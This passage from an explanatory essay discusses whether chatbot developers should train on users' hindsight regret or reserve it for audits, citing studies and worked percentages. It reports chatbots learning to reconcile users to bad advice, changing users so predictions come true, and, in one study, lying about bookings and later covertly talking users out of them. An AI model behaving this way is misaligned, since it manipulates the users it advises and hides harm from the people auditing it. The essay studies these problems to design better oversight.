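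Developers could test such predictions. Before giving advice, a model could record the probability that the user will endorse it in six months, and the developer could then ask a random sample of users whether they do. If only half of the users given a 90% probability endorsed the advice, the developer would know not to trust the predictions. If 90% did, the predictions would be accurate, but the developer would still have to check that the model hadn't made them come true by changing the users.

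### Training on regret or auditing with it

A company that has measured its users' regret can use those measurements to train the chatbot, or keep them out of training and use them only to audit the results.

The main reason for keeping regret out of training is that training can make it a poor indicator of bad advice. Suppose 30% of a chatbot's recommendations are bad for the user, and people come to regret 40% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. The overall regret rate is 19%. The company trains the chatbot to reduce regret, and it becomes better at reconciling people to bad recommendations, so that they regret only 12% of them. The overall rate falls to about 11%, although the advice is no better. The company also can no longer use regret to detect bad advice, because people now regret good and bad advice at almost the same rate.

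When Williams and colleagues tried to make their model safer, some of the harm similarly remained and became less visible. They mixed standard safety examples into its training data, up to 75% of the total in some runs. The model did better on public tests for flattery and toxic language, but it kept encouraging vulnerable users almost as much as before. Using another AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and instead talked more users out of making them, which was harder to detect.

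One argument for training chatbots on regret is that a company that reserves hindsight ratings for its audit may train on immediate ratings instead. Liang and colleagues found a regret rate of 23% with hindsight ratings and 64% with immediate ones. It would make little sense to let a chatbot keep misleading customers in order to preserve a way of measuring their regret.

If an audit finds a lot of regret, the company will presumably change the chatbot and repeat the audit. A company that builds twenty versions and releases the one with the least regret has selected for low regret, even if no ratings entered the training data. This selection is much weaker than training on thousands of individual ratings, because the company learns only one number about each version. But the more often the company repeats the process, the less it can learn from an audit result.

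The best use of regret probably depends on what people regret. If Ana regrets choosing her fund because the chatbot hid its bad years, her complaint concerns a fact that the chatbot can't change by talking to her. Training on such complaints is reasonably safe, especially if the company records what she wants before the conversation and judges the result by that. As the dishwasher example shows, the company should also tell her about the options she missed. But if the company asks whether she still approves of having become a bolder investor, the chatbot can influence her answer by changing her. Rewarding it for her approval would encourage it to change her further, so her answer is more useful in an audit than in training.

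Such an audit needs to be kept somewhat separate from training. The company could put questions it didn't use in training to users whose ratings it has never trained on, and compare their answers with those of people who used a neutral chatbot. It should deliberately include many vulnerable users, since a random sample would contain few. It also needs to examine conversations like the ones in training, because Williams and colleagues found behaviour there that public tests had missed. Outsiders can't usually see those conversations, so an independent auditor would need the company's cooperation.
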